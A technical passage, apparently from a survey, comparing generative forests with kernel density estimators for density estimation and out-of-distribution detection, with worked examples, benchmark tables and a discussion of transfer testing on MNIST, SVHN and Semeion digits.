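The mixture also changes how much each tree's vote counts. A GeF weights all trees equally, while GeF+ weights each tree in proportion to the density it gives the input. Suppose one tree gives a wine a density of 0.09 and a 90% probability of being good, while two others each give it a density of 0.01 and a 20% probability. A GeF averages 90%, 20% and 20% to get 43%, so it predicts "poor". GeF+ gives the first tree nine times the weight of each of the others and gets 77%, so it predicts "good". The GeF+ value for p(x) is the average of the three densities, 0.11/3, or about 0.037.

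With many features, the densities from different trees can differ by orders of magnitude, so a few trees may determine the label. The model then loses some of the averaging that makes random forests accurate. Correia and colleagues found that when values were missing, GeF+ classified slightly worse than GeF but still clearly better than a random forest that fills in missing values from similar examples. They consider a small loss of accuracy common in fully generative models.

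More recent joint models face a similar trade-off. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with pairs of separate classifiers and generators on 29 datasets. At a given computing budget, a single joint model rarely beat the best pair but often came close. A probabilistic circuit was the best joint model at the smallest budgets. The comparison covered prediction and the realism of generated data, so it doesn't show which model best detects out-of-distribution inputs.

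A warning system can avoid the loss of accuracy by taking the label from the GeF and the alarm from GeF+, because both use the same trees. The label and the density then no longer belong to one joint distribution, but this does not affect an alarm that only compares p(x) with a threshold.

### Robustness is not input density

The sum-node weights are estimated from limited data, and slightly different weights might change a prediction. In their paper on robust classification, Correia and colleagues redistribute a fraction ε of the total weight at each sum node arbitrarily. For a node with weights 0.2 and 0.8, ε = 0.1 allows the first weight to be anything from 0.18 to 0.28. The robustness of a prediction is the largest ε for which no allowed change alters the label. On 12 datasets, more robust predictions were more likely to be correct.

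In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) extended the calculation to other ways of varying the weights. They used the GeF+ mixture and kept the trees' weights fixed and equal. On 11 datasets, they used various scores to reject the least trustworthy predictions and measured the accuracy of the rest.

| Score used for rejection | Accuracy after rejecting 25% | Accuracy after rejecting 90% |
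|---|---|---|
| Robustness, with weights varied by total variation distance | 86.5% | 90.5% |
| Predictive entropy | 85.3% | 81.4% |

Rejecting more predictions based on predictive entropy lowered accuracy, so the forest's lowest-entropy predictions were not its most accurate. The best score at the 90% level was 91.7%, but it required retraining the classifier on resampled data.

A prediction is robust if p(x, y) for the predicted label stays above p(x, y) for every other label as the weights vary. Making every leaf's density for an input a thousand times smaller would not change any of these comparisons, so robustness, like p(y|x), does not measure how rare the input is.

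In Correia and colleagues' examples with handwritten digits, a 9 with an incomplete circle can have a high density because the shape is common, but its label is not robust because it is hard to tell from a 4. A misshapen digit can have a low density and a robust label, and they advise against trusting the model's confidence in that case. Detavernier and De Bock leave testing their new measures under distribution shift to future work.

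### Splits chosen for the label

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Correia and colleagues objected that its trees are the same as those of an ordinary classifier. The reviewer suspected that the trees suit only tasks related to predicting the label and that the paper oversold them as general density models. The reviewer wanted a comparison with LearnSPN on the full dataset and with other tree-based density models, and noted that the paper didn't mention isolation forests, a popular method for detecting outliers. After the rebuttal, the reviewer still favoured accepting the paper but said the concerns remained.

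The problem could arise, for example, when feature A determines the label, while features B and C are irrelevant to it but almost always rise and fall together. A tree can separate the labels by splitting on A alone, and a factorised leaf then treats B and C as independent. If both follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95, the leaf gives the pairs (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same log-density of −5.8. The correct values are −2.7 and about −81. The leaf would still give a low density to an extreme value of B or C alone, but it would miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.

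The forest's design offers some protection. A leaf that becomes pure early may contain many examples, and LearnSPN can then model the link between B and C. Each split also considers only a random subset of the features, so some splits cannot use A and the tree may have to split on B or C instead. How much this helps depends on the settings, and the reviewer asked for tests that vary the number of features considered per split.

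*Adversarial Random Forests for Density Estimation and Generative Modeling* (Watson, Kapar and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection and tests it directly. Watson and colleagues simulated ten correlated features with a joint normal distribution and a label that depended on some of them. They compared GeFs with their own forests, which ignore the label. GeFs modelled new data better than forests with uniform leaves, but the forests that ignore the label achieved a higher likelihood than GeFs at every sample size and for every share of informative features.

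The forests trained on labels improved when fewer features were informative, which fits the objection less well. Watson and colleagues explain that splits on uninformative features are effectively random, and random splits are known to work well on noisy data. In their simulation, each informative feature kept the same strength, so having fewer of them also made the labels noisier. Noisy labels make trees grow deeper, so the simulation is weak evidence about the case of A, B and C, where a clean label lets the trees stop early.

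The objection is therefore a valid criticism of GeFs as density models. It matters less for out-of-distribution detection, which only requires giving unfamiliar inputs lower likelihoods than familiar ones. GeF+ did this about as well as a kernel density estimator on the wine data and better on the digits data. The main risk is missing an input whose features are individually ordinary but together violate a relationship unrelated to the label.

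### Forests grown to model the inputs

Several kinds of forest choose their splits without the label. Density estimation trees, for example, choose them to reduce the squared error of the density itself. Watson and colleagues' adversarial random forests look for cells in which the features are independent, so that a factorised leaf is correct. The training has four steps:

1. Create synthetic data by sampling each feature separately, which destroys any relationship between features.
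2. Train a random forest to distinguish the real data from the synthetic data. To succeed, its splits must pick up those relationships.
3. Create new synthetic data by choosing leaves in proportion to the real data they contain and sampling each feature separately within the leaf.
4. Train another forest to distinguish these from the real data. If its accuracy is close to 50%, stop and keep the previous forest's splits. Otherwise, repeat from step 3 with the new forest.

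For A, B and C, the first synthetic dataset would contain many points like (2, −2), and the forest would learn to separate them from the real ones. The final density has the same form as GeF+'s with factorised leaves. Each tree finds the leaf that the input falls into and multiplies that leaf's share of the data by a product of single-feature densities, and the results are averaged over the trees. The two methods differ mainly in where they place the splits.

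On a benchmark of 20 datasets, adversarial random forests had the second-best average rank among six methods, ahead of RAT-SPNs and einsum networks. They were less successful at finding independent features in MNIST images, where the classifier could still distinguish real from synthetic data about 65% of the time after five rounds. Deeper trees would bring the features closer to independence but leave fewer examples in each leaf for estimating the densities.

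Outliers in the training data raise the estimated density in regions where the detector should flag inputs. In *Median of Forests for Robust Density Estimation*, Wen, Betken and Huang (2025) fit forests with random splits to several random subsamples of the data and take the median of their densities at each point. Within these forests, an outlier affects the estimate only in its own cell, and an outlier that appears in only a few subsamples has little influence on the median. The paper also applies the method to anomaly detection.

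*Generative Forests* (Nock and Guillame-Bert, 2023) introduces models that share a name with GeFs but work differently. Their trees learn to distinguish the training data from uniformly distributed points, and the forest combines the trees by intersecting their leaves instead of averaging their densities. An input falls into one leaf of each tree, and its density is the share of the training data in the region where those leaves overlap, divided by the region's volume.

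Suppose two features range from 0 to 1, and 40% of the data have low values of both, 40% have high values of both, and 10% fall in each of the two mixed quarters. One tree splits the first feature at 0.5 and the other splits the second. Each split puts half of the data on either side, so with uniform leaves each tree gives a density of 1 everywhere, and so does their average. Intersecting the two trees' leaves gives the four quarters of the square, with densities of 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 where the features agree and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 where they don't, which captures the relationship between the features that averaging misses.

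Many intersections contain no training data, however, so every input in them gets a density of zero. Nock and Guillame-Bert suggest stopping the calculation before the region becomes empty, but the value then depends on the order in which the calculation goes through the trees. In their density estimation tests, the forests were significantly better than a kernel density estimator on nine datasets, significantly worse on three, and not significantly different on the other five.

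## Kernel density estimators as the comparison

Correia and colleagues compared GeF+ with a much older density model, the kernel density estimator (KDE), which averages small bumps centred on the training examples. A KDE needs almost no training beyond storing those examples. The width of the bumps affects how well a KDE detects out-of-distribution inputs, and therefore what the comparison shows about GeF+.

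### The formula and the bandwidth

For a single feature with training values x₁ to xₙ, the density is

p(x) = (1/(n h)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h), with the sum running over the training examples i.

The kernel K is the shape of the bump, usually a standard normal curve, and the bandwidth h is its width. Dividing by h keeps the area of each bump at 1.

Suppose the training values are 0, 1 and 5, and the query is x = 3. At bandwidth 1, the query lies 3 bandwidths from the first value and 2 from each of the others. The bumps have heights of 0.004, 0.054 and 0.054 at the query, so the density, which is their average, is 0.037 and the log-density is −3.3. At bandwidth 0.2, the same distances are 15, 10 and 10 bandwidths, and the log-density drops to −49.7.

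This matters for a detector because the ranking of inputs changes too. The table includes a second query at −1.9. The last column gives a measure of fit used to choose the bandwidth.

| Bandwidth | log p(3) | log p(−1.9) | Leave-one-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −49.7 | −45.5 | −225.0 |
| 1 | −3.3 | −3.7 | −13.8 |
| 2.25 | −2.3 | −2.7 | −8.4 |
| 3.3 | −2.4 | −2.7 | −8.0 |

With narrow bumps, only the nearest training value matters. It is 1.9 away for −1.9 and 2 away for 3, so 3 looks slightly stranger. With wider bumps, training values on both sides of 3 add to its density, and 3 becomes the more ordinary of the two. If the bandwidth is extremely large, a KDE ranks inputs by their distance from the mean of the data. Here the mean is 2, so the KDE would rank 2 as the most normal input, even though 2 never occurred in training.

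With d features, the usual choice is a product kernel, which multiplies one bump per feature:

p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ Πⱼ (1/hⱼ) K((xⱼ − xᵢⱼ)/hⱼ), with j running over the features.

Many programs use the same bandwidth h for every feature, which makes the result depend on the units. If two wines differ by 30 milligrams per litre in sulphur dioxide and by 0.005 grams per cubic centimetre in density, then at h = 1 the first difference lowers the logarithm of the kernel by 450 and the second by about 0.00001, so the wine's density has almost no effect on the KDE. Recording sulphur dioxide in grams per litre would shrink its effect a millionfold, to 0.00045. This could change the KDE's ranking of the wines, although a change of units never changes their ranking by true probability density.

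The standard remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, but this gives an irrelevant feature as much influence as a useful one. *Explainable Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Random Forest* (Harvey, Rosaler and colleagues, 2025) describes such data preparation as a bottleneck for organisations that handle many different datasets, because each may need an expert's judgement.

### Choosing the bandwidth

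Rules of thumb give the bandwidth that would have the smallest average error if the data were roughly normal. For one feature, a common rule is h = 1.06 s n^(−1/5), where s is the standard deviation. The values 0, 1 and 5 have a standard deviation of 2.65, so the rule gives 2.25. For d features, Scott's rule multiplies each feature's standard deviation by n^(−1/(4+d)). These rules make the bumps too wide when the data form separate clusters, because the standard deviation then mostly measures the distance between clusters.

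The alternative is to choose the bandwidth that makes unseen data most probable. The training likelihood can't be used for this because every training value sits at the peak of its own bump, so the likelihood grows without limit as the bandwidth h shrinks to zero. Leave-one-out cross-validation instead removes each example in turn, computes its log-density from the others, and adds up the results. In the table, the total is highest at a bandwidth of about 3.3.

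That choice is mostly due to the isolated value at 5, which contributes −9.6 of the total of −13.8 at bandwidth 1. A few outliers can therefore widen the bumps everywhere and make the detector less sensitive. De Melo Costa, Rimmel and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization*, addressed this problem in a method related to the KDE. Their method predicts each input as a weighted average of nearby training examples and scores the input by its distance from that prediction. They chose the bandwidth by leave-one-out error but ignored the largest 10% of errors. This raised the mean ROC AUC over 47 datasets only from 0.866 to 0.871.

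Cross-validation finds a bandwidth that suits familiar data. A different bandwidth may be better for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but developers usually have no examples of those to tune it on.

### A KDE is a shallow circuit

A KDE with product kernels is a probabilistic circuit. Each one-dimensional kernel is a leaf, each of the n training examples has a product node that multiplies its leaves, and a single sum node adds the products with weights of 1/n. The circuit is decomposable because the leaves under each product node cover different features, and smooth because every product node covers all the features.

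A KDE can therefore handle missing features exactly. If a wine's sugar reading is missing, we set every sugar leaf to 1, which removes that factor from each product. Both GeF+ and a KDE can compute marginals, so this ability gives GeF+ no advantage.

A KDE can take much more computation per query than a GeF+. With 10,000 training wines and 11 measurements per wine, a KDE has 110,000 leaves, and a direct calculation evaluates all of them. In a GeF+ with 100 trees, a complete input follows one path through each tree. If each path has about 14 tests and the leaves are factorised, the query takes about 1,400 comparisons and 1,100 leaf density evaluations. The gap narrows when features are missing, because the input can then reach many leaves in every tree.

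The KDE may use less memory than the trees. A hundred trees with 2,000 leaves each contain 200,000 leaf models in total, twenty times the number of examples the KDE stores. The size of a random sum-product network is fixed in advance, so its memory use and query time do not grow with the training set.

A KDE's measured speed depends heavily on the size of the dataset. De Melo Costa and colleagues ran detectors on a single processor core over the 47 datasets of ADBench, a standard collection of tabular data for anomaly detection. The median scoring time was 0.21 seconds for a KDE and 0.009 seconds for an isolation forest, which scores inputs by how few random splits separate them from the rest. The KDE did not finish on five datasets. On the large datasets in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025), a KDE took almost 4,900 times as long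 to score inputs as the small neural network that the paper introduces. But a KDE was the fastest density estimator on the synthetic data in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja, 2026).

Storing fewer examples is a simple way to speed up a KDE. De Melo Costa and colleagues limited their kernel method to 2,000 stored examples and tested it on the three largest ADBench datasets. With 20,000 training examples available, the limit cut fitting time from between 265 and 1,030 seconds to less than 9 seconds, and changed the ROC AUC by at most 0.005. They didn't run this test on a KDE, though the two methods use the stored examples in much the same way.

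### Categories, clusters and labels

A normal curve makes little sense for a categorical feature such as a wine's region. Many users apply one-hot encoding, which replaces the category with a column of zeros and ones for each region. Ang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warn in *RFOD* that this can add many dimensions and obscure the meaning of the categories. One-hot encoding also interacts badly with standardisation. If 1% of the wines come from some region, its column has a standard deviation of 0.1, so after scaling, those wines are at least 10 units from all the others. At bandwidth 1, the other wines contribute practically nothing to the KDE's density estimate for a wine from that region, which therefore depends on only 1% of the data.

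A better solution is a kernel for categories, which gives most of the probability to the stored category and spreads the rest over the others. Generative forests don't need a special kernel because each leaf holds a table of category frequencies.

A basic KDE also uses the same bump for every training example. If one group of wines is very uniform and another is varied, a bandwidth that suits the first leaves gaps between members of the second. A forest with normal leaves estimates a separate width for each feature in each leaf. Adaptive KDEs give each training example its own bandwidth, but they have more settings to choose.

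Where features are strongly related, the KDE can do better. In the earlier example, features B and C had a correlation of 0.95, and the factorised leaf gave (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same log-density of −5.8. With plenty of data and a bandwidth of 0.3, a KDE gives them −3.2 and −29.8. The correct values are −2.7 and −81, so the KDE gives the second point far too high a density but still ranks it well below the first. It does this without modelling the relationship explicitly, because no training example lies near (2, −2).

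A KDE fitted to all the inputs can't predict labels, but fitting one KDE per class gives a generative classifier. If two good wines lie at 0 and 1 and a poor one at 5, then at x = 3 with bandwidth 1, the good wines' kernels add up to 0.058 and the poor wine's kernel is 0.054, so a wine there has a 52% probability of being good. If every class has the same bandwidth, summing the joint densities over the labels gives the original KDE. This classifier weights features by their scale rather than their relevance to the label, whereas a forest picks the features that best separate the labels. In practice, a KDE is more likely to be used to flag out-of-distribution inputs alongside a separate classifier.

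### The curse of dimensionality

The mean squared error of a KDE at a point has two parts. Smoothing flattens peaks and fills valleys, which causes a bias proportional to h² and hence a squared bias proportional to h⁴. Chance variation in the sample adds a variance proportional to 1/(n h^d), since the number of training examples within about one bandwidth of the point is proportional to n h^d. Widening the bumps increases the first part and reduces the second. The sum is smallest when h shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4+d)), and the mean squared error then falls in proportion to

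n^(−4/(4+d)).

This result assumes independent training examples, a symmetric kernel with finite variance and a density with continuous second derivatives near the point. It fails at a sharp edge, such as a sugar content of zero, where part of each bump extends into impossible values.

To make the error ten times smaller, a KDE with d features needs 10^((4+d)/4) times as much data. That is 18 times as much for one feature, about 5,600 times for 11 features, and 10¹⁹⁷ times for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit.

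No method, including circuits and forests, can achieve a faster rate for every density with this degree of smoothness. A model can do better only if it exploits some further structure in the data. For example, if the 784 pixels consisted of independent pairs, a circuit with that structure would only have to estimate two-dimensional densities. A KDE can also improve on this rate if the data lie close to a surface with few dimensions, as images of digits roughly do.

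### A poor density can still rank well

An out-of-distribution detector can use inaccurate densities as long as they rank inputs in the right order. If a model's log-densities are all exactly half the true values, an image with a true log-density of −2,000 gets −1,000. That error is very large, but the ranking is the same as with the true densities, and so is the ROC AUC.

Friedland, Gentzel and Jensen, in *Classifier-Adjusted Density Estimation for Anomaly Detection and One-Class Classification*, tested how well crude density estimates detect anomalies. They divided the classes of 13 datasets into normal and anomalous in 76 ways, and trained only on the normal classes. One of their models fitted a separate KDE to each feature and multiplied the results. It was often among the best, although it ignores all relationships between features. Even a box around the training data, which labels everything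 outside as anomalous, gave a high ROC AUC in many cases.

The crude estimates worked because many of the anomalies had extreme values of individual features. Friedland and colleagues simulated data with five normally distributed features and compared each model's ranking of inputs with the ranking by true density. As the correlation between the features grew, the product of single-feature KDEs did increasingly worse than a version that used a classifier to correct for the relationships between features that the product ignores.

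A full KDE, with one bump per training example over all the features, makes different mistakes. On the synthetic data of Marszałek and colleagues, it ranked 67% to 74% of pairs of points correctly by true density, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model in their comparison ranked 72% to 78% correctly. But many of those pairs consist of two fairly ordinary points, and a detector mostly needs to separate ordinary points from distant ones.

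Ranking fails when the error is systematically larger for unfamiliar inputs. For example, wide kernels add density to the gap between two clusters, so an input in that gap can score higher than a genuine input at the outer edge of either cluster.

### KDE in recent benchmarks

Most recent tests of tabular detectors use the datasets in ADBench, which range from medical records to credit card fraud. Some tests train the detector only on normal examples, and others leave unlabelled anomalies in the training data.

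A KDE trained only on normal examples performs better than most other detectors. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* compared 45 detectors on all 47 datasets, training on half of the normal examples. The KDE had the fourth-best average rank by ROC AUC, ahead of the other 20 classical methods and most of the deep ones. De Melo Costa and colleagues calculated a mean ROC AUC of 0.845 for the KDE from the same runs, compared with 0.831 for an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. Their own kernel method scored highest, at 0.871.

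The KDE did this without tuning. The benchmark used the default settings of PyOD, a library of anomaly detectors, which set the bandwidth to 1 for every dataset.

The results from Marszałek and colleagues are less favourable. They also trained on normal examples, but the KDE scored lower than both a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to the closest training examples, and a Gaussian mixture, at 0.879. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) fitted 17 methods to data that included the anomalies and then scored the same data. The table gives mean ROC AUCs.

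| Benchmark | Training data | KDE | Nearest neighbours | Isolation forest | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marszałek and colleagues | Normal only | 0.823 | 0.871 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| Diop | Includes anomalies | 0.708 | 0.729 | 0.762 | 0.777 |

The KDE beats the isolation forest in the first row and loses to it in the second. Diop skipped the slowest methods on datasets with more than 20,000 rows, so the averages in the second row may not cover the same datasets. Contamination is still a plausible cause of the reversal, because a KDE places a kernel on every training point, including anomalies, which raises the density there. In the example with values 0, 1 and 5, a KDE with bandwidth 1 gives 5 a log-density of −9.6 when fitted to the other two values. When fitted to all three, it gives 5 a log-density of −2.0, and 5 no longer stands out. Marszałek and colleagues also tested contaminated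 training data, which lowered the nearest-neighbour score from 0.871 to 0.700 and the Gaussian mixture's from 0.879 to 0.659.

The KDE's results also varied widely between datasets. Diop ranked it 11th of 17 on average, yet it was the best method on more datasets than the isolation forest, which ranked second. Harvey and colleagues placed it 8th of 15 on 26 datasets that included anomalies, though most differences between detectors were not statistically significant. The best detector in that test was a random forest trained to distinguish the real data from uniformly distributed points.

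Harvey and colleagues left out some ADBench datasets because the points labelled as anomalies are an ordinary class. In one dataset, the anomalies are handwritten zeros and the normal data are the other nine digits. This is a fair objection to using the dataset to test methods for finding errors in data, but an out-of-distribution detector should catch a class missing from training.

Deep methods don't have a consistent advantage on these datasets, and De Melo Costa and colleagues offer one explanation. Many deep detectors train a network to reproduce normal inputs, or to map them to some other fixed target, and treat a large error as a sign that an input is abnormal. With enough training, the network also becomes accurate on unfamiliar inputs, so its error becomes less useful for detecting them. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, an autoencoder's ROC AUC fell by 0.128 from its peak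 during prolonged training, while its training loss kept improving. A KDE has no such training phase, and its density always falls towards zero far from the stored examples.

None of these benchmarks includes GeF+ or any other probabilistic circuit, so the direct comparison with a KDE comes from Correia and colleagues' own experiments with digits and wine.

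## Transfer testing on handwritten digits

Correia and colleagues compared GeF+ with a KDE by transfer testing, which examines a trained model's output on data from a different domain. Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) developed the test in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* to find out whether image classifiers become less certain when the source of their images changes. They looked only at label probabilities, whereas later researchers reused two of their digit datasets to examine the input density.

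### The protocol

The test has five steps:

1. Train a model on one domain. In the digit experiments this is MNIST, whose grey images measure 28 × 28 pixels.
2. Convert images from another domain to the same format, so that the model accepts them.
3. Leave the model unchanged.
4. Score images from both domains, using only MNIST images that were not in the training set.
5. Compare the two sets of scores with histograms or a ROC AUC.

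The fourth step uses held-out MNIST images because a model may give its training images unusually high densities. Comparing training images with out-of-distribution ones would then make the detector look better than it is.

Bradshaw and colleagues used three foreign datasets, all of which show the digits 0 to 9.

| Dataset | Images | Origin | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANOMNIST | 900 | One of the three researchers drew them in the style of MNIST | None described |
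| Semeion | 1,593 | Handwriting from 80 people | Enlarged from 16 × 16 pixels |
| SVHN | 26,032 | Street-view photographs of house numbers | Shrunk and turned grey |

### Label probabilities on foreign digits

Bradshaw and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, a deeper one, and a hybrid version of each. The hybrids end in a Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on how similar an image's features are to a set of reference points. When the features are far from all of these points, the hybrid gives the labels nearly equal probabilities, whereas an ordinary network can still give one label a high probability.

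For each dataset, they measured accuracy and the average of log p(y|x) for the correct label. They call this average the log-likelihood, but it evaluates the label probabilities, not the input density.

A classifier that cannot tell which of ten digits an image shows should give each a probability of 0.1. Its average log-probability for the correct digit is then ln 0.1, or about −2.3. A much lower average means that the classifier often gave a wrong digit high probability. For example, a classifier that gives the correct digit almost all the probability on half of the images and one millionth on the other half has an accuracy of 50%, but its average is −6.9, far worse than if it had given all ten digits equal probability on every image.

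Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, then the average log-probability of the correct label.

| Classifier | MNIST | ANOMNIST | Semeion | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.990, −0.039 | 0.781, −1.125 | 0.249, −9.609 | 0.304, −4.687 |
| Small hybrid | 0.993, −0.038 | 0.831, −0.818 | 0.320, −2.841 | 0.276, −2.151 |
| Deeper network | 0.996, −0.021 | 0.889, −0.456 | 0.450, −4.836 | 0.371, −2.837 |
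| Deeper hybrid | 0.994, −0.040 | 0.867, −0.864 | 0.317, −3.458 | 0.232, −2.599 |

On Semeion, the small network's average log-probability of −9.609 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.00007 for the correct digit, and the small hybrid's −2.841 corresponds to 0.058. On SVHN, the small hybrid was slightly less accurate than the small network, but its average was much better because it assigned less probability to its wrong answers.

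Part of this advantage comes from the hybrids' output layer, which gives every digit a probability of at least 0.00011 and so keeps their average from falling below −9.1. The same limit would raise the small network's Semeion average to about −7 or higher. But a hybrid that was always certain, and right 32% of the time, would score about −6.2. The actual hybrid scored far higher, so it really was less confident on these images.

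The hybrids were not better in every case. The deeper network classified 89% of the ANOMNIST digits correctly, and its hybrid had lower accuracy and a worse average.

These averages measure how well the label probabilities fit a dataset other than the training one, but they can't be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs in deployment because computing them requires the correct labels. A deployed system could monitor label entropy instead, but this would miss out-of-distribution images that the model labels confidently.

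### From label probabilities to input densities

Peharz and colleagues kept the protocol but replaced label uncertainty with p(x). They used the RAT-SPN trained with λ = 0.2, which learns the distribution of the images as well as the labels.

Peharz and colleagues first applied the method to MNIST's own test images. After inspecting the histogram of log-densities, they chose cut-offs of −2,000 and −850, which marked off roughly the 5% least probable and 5% most probable images. The least probable digits looked peculiar, and of ten that the circuit had misclassified, there were two they couldn't recognise either. The misclassified digits among the most probable images were mostly ordinary-looking but ambiguous, such as 2s that resemble 7s. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, the least probable images had low contrast and filled the frame.

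Peharz and colleagues then scored SVHN and Semeion. In the histograms of log p(x), both datasets were clearly separate from the MNIST test images, even on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes small overlaps easier to see. They gave no ROC AUC, so the size of the remaining overlap is unknown.

They also tested whether averaging the outputs of any good classifier would produce the same warning, since a RAT-SPN computes p(x) by averaging its ten class outputs. They applied the calculation to an ordinary neural network trained on MNIST and called the result a "mock-likelihood", because it isn't a probability density. The values were more spread out for the foreign digits than for MNIST, but the histograms overlapped heavily.

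This control shows that the calculation alone does not guarantee a useful warning. The control doesn't isolate the effect of learning p(x), because the network differs from the circuit in both architecture and training. A RAT-SPN trained with λ = 1 would have been a closer comparison, as it has the same architecture but is trained only to classify.

Other networks' summed outputs have also worked much better. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) tested the energy score, which sums a classifier's outputs over the classes in much the same way. With a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, the score's ROC AUC was above 0.99 against clothing, textures and three collections of photographs. The paper did not test it on SVHN or Semeion as unfamiliar data, so this result doesn't contradict the mock-likelihood's failure, but that failure can't be assumed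 to hold for classifiers in general.

The change from label entropy to input density matters for circuits too. Ventola and colleagues trained RAT-SPNs on SVHN in colour and used label entropy to detect images from other datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of SVHN test images, this method detected only 24% of the images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. They concluded that circuits "don't know what they don't know", but this experiment tested the circuits' label probabilities, not p(x).

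### ROC AUCs for the forest and the KDE

Correia and colleagues repeated the test with a random forest, the GeF+ made from it, and a KDE with normal kernels. They trained all three on MNIST and took the unfamiliar images from SVHN and Semeion. The last column of the table converts each AUC to the share of pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar image, that the score ranks in the wrong order.

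| Score | ROC AUC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Label entropy of the random forest | 0.943 | 5.7% |
| Log-density from the KDE | 0.977 | 2.3% |
| Log-density from GeF+ | 0.992 | 0.8% |

The entropy and the GeF+ density are computed from the same trees, so the rise from 0.943 to 0.992 comes from a better score rather than better splits. Entropy was still fairly effective, probably because the trees disagree about strange images, which spreads their average vote over several digits.

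The comparison with the KDE is harder to interpret because the KDE's ranking depends on its bandwidth. The KDE's histograms cover log-densities from about −900 to −700, roughly what a bandwidth of 1 would give for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, where the highest possible value is −720. A different bandwidth might have narrowed or widened the gap.

A single AUC can also be high despite poor results on the smaller dataset. If Correia and colleagues pooled all the SVHN and Semeion images, 94% of the unfamiliar images came from SVHN. A detector that separated SVHN perfectly but did no better than chance on Semeion would then score 0.971, only slightly below the KDE. GeF+ must have done better than chance on Semeion, since a pooled AUC of 0.992 would require an AUC of at least 0.86 on that dataset.

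The AUCs have no error bars. With full test sets, a different sample of images would typically change them by less than 0.001, so the choice of test images would not explain the ranking of the three methods. Retraining the forest might change the AUCs more, and other foreign datasets could change them a lot.

### What the black border gives away

The creators of MNIST scaled each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box and placed it in a 28 × 28 frame. The 384 pixels outside the box, almost half of the image, are black. House-number photographs fill the frame, and some Semeion digits reach the edge. Bradshaw and colleagues suggested that this missing margin was why their classifiers performed so poorly on Semeion.

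A density model can use the border to detect foreign images without representing the shape of any digit. Almost all the digits stored in a KDE have black borders. With a bandwidth of 1, a border brightness of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the log-density by 0.45²/2, or about 0.1, per pixel. Over the 384 border pixels this adds up to about 39, so a grey border like this would make even a perfect MNIST digit about e³⁹ times less probable.

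The border may also account for some of GeF+'s advantage over label entropy. A tree can't split on a pixel that is black in every training image, so these pixels don't affect the entropy, but the densities in the leaves include them.

Yang and colleagues tested how well simple image statistics distinguish MNIST from other datasets. They took the first layer of a network trained on MNIST and kept only the mean and standard deviation of each channel, which describe an image's overall style but not where its strokes are. A mixture of three normal distributions over these statistics separated MNIST from six other datasets with ROC AUCs between 0.998 and 0.9997. Their method includes a fine-tuning step that makes the statistics more uniform across MNIST, so this baseline is more complex than measuring brightness.

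The six datasets contained letters, clothing, textures and photographs, so this is only indirect evidence about SVHN and Semeion. Computing the ROC AUC of average border brightness on the images Correia and colleagues used would be a direct check. They compared GeF+ with label entropy and a KDE, but not with a baseline like this.

Similar shortcuts exist outside MNIST. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (2019) found that background brightness strongly affected p(x) for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) fitted an even cruder model, a mixture of three normal distributions over individual pixel values, to the same photographs. Its average precision (the share of flagged images that are unfamiliar, averaged over thresholds) was 97% to almost 100% on four of five other datasets and 58%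 on the fifth. When the unfamiliar images were a class held out from CIFAR-10 itself, its average precision was only 11%. Guessing would give about 10% if the held-out class made up a tenth of the test images.

Holding out digits within MNIST removes most of the clues about which dataset an image came from. Bhumika K and colleagues reduced the images to 7 × 7 black-and-white pixels, trained a circuit on one digit at a time, and treated each of the others as unfamiliar. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, p(x) flagged 49.8% of the unfamiliar digits, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. It also flagged 7.9% of new images of the familiar digit, rather than the intended 5%, because the circuit did not match the real data exactly.

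This test is harder than the ones with SVHN and Semeion because of the low resolution, and it used a different type of circuit, so the results are not directly comparable with the GeF+ result. They still suggest that a near-perfect score on other datasets is a poor guide to how well p(x) detects unfamiliar shapes from the same source as the training data.

Brightness is still a useful clue if the aim is to detect a change of source. For example, a hospital might want to know that its scanner has started producing darker images. But images from another source may have the same brightness and borders as the training data.

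### Whether a house number should raise an alarm

SVHN shows the same ten digits as MNIST, so a good enough classifier could label its images correctly. Yang and colleagues therefore count SVHN as familiar, along with the handwritten digits in USPS, and treat it as a mistake when a detector flags images from either set. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a collection of detection benchmarks, includes tests that follow the same rule, because a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog.

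When Yang and colleagues applied this rule by adding SVHN and USPS to the familiar test images, the ROC AUC of softmax confidence for detecting letters fell from 0.888 to 0.325. The average for the first-layer statistics fell from above 0.99 to about 0.7. Under the same rule, the low densities that GeF+ assigns to house numbers would count as false alarms.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a more practical standard called failure detection, which counts a shifted image as familiar only if the classifier labels it correctly. Bradshaw and colleagues' small network misclassified 75% of Semeion and 70% of SVHN, so flagging those images would mostly have prevented errors. It classified 78% of ANOMNIST correctly, so flagging that dataset would mostly have rejected correct answers. Peharz and colleagues expected most classifiers to do poorly on digits from other datasets, which is a reasonable argument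 for flagging them, but it weakens as classifiers get better at handling new styles.

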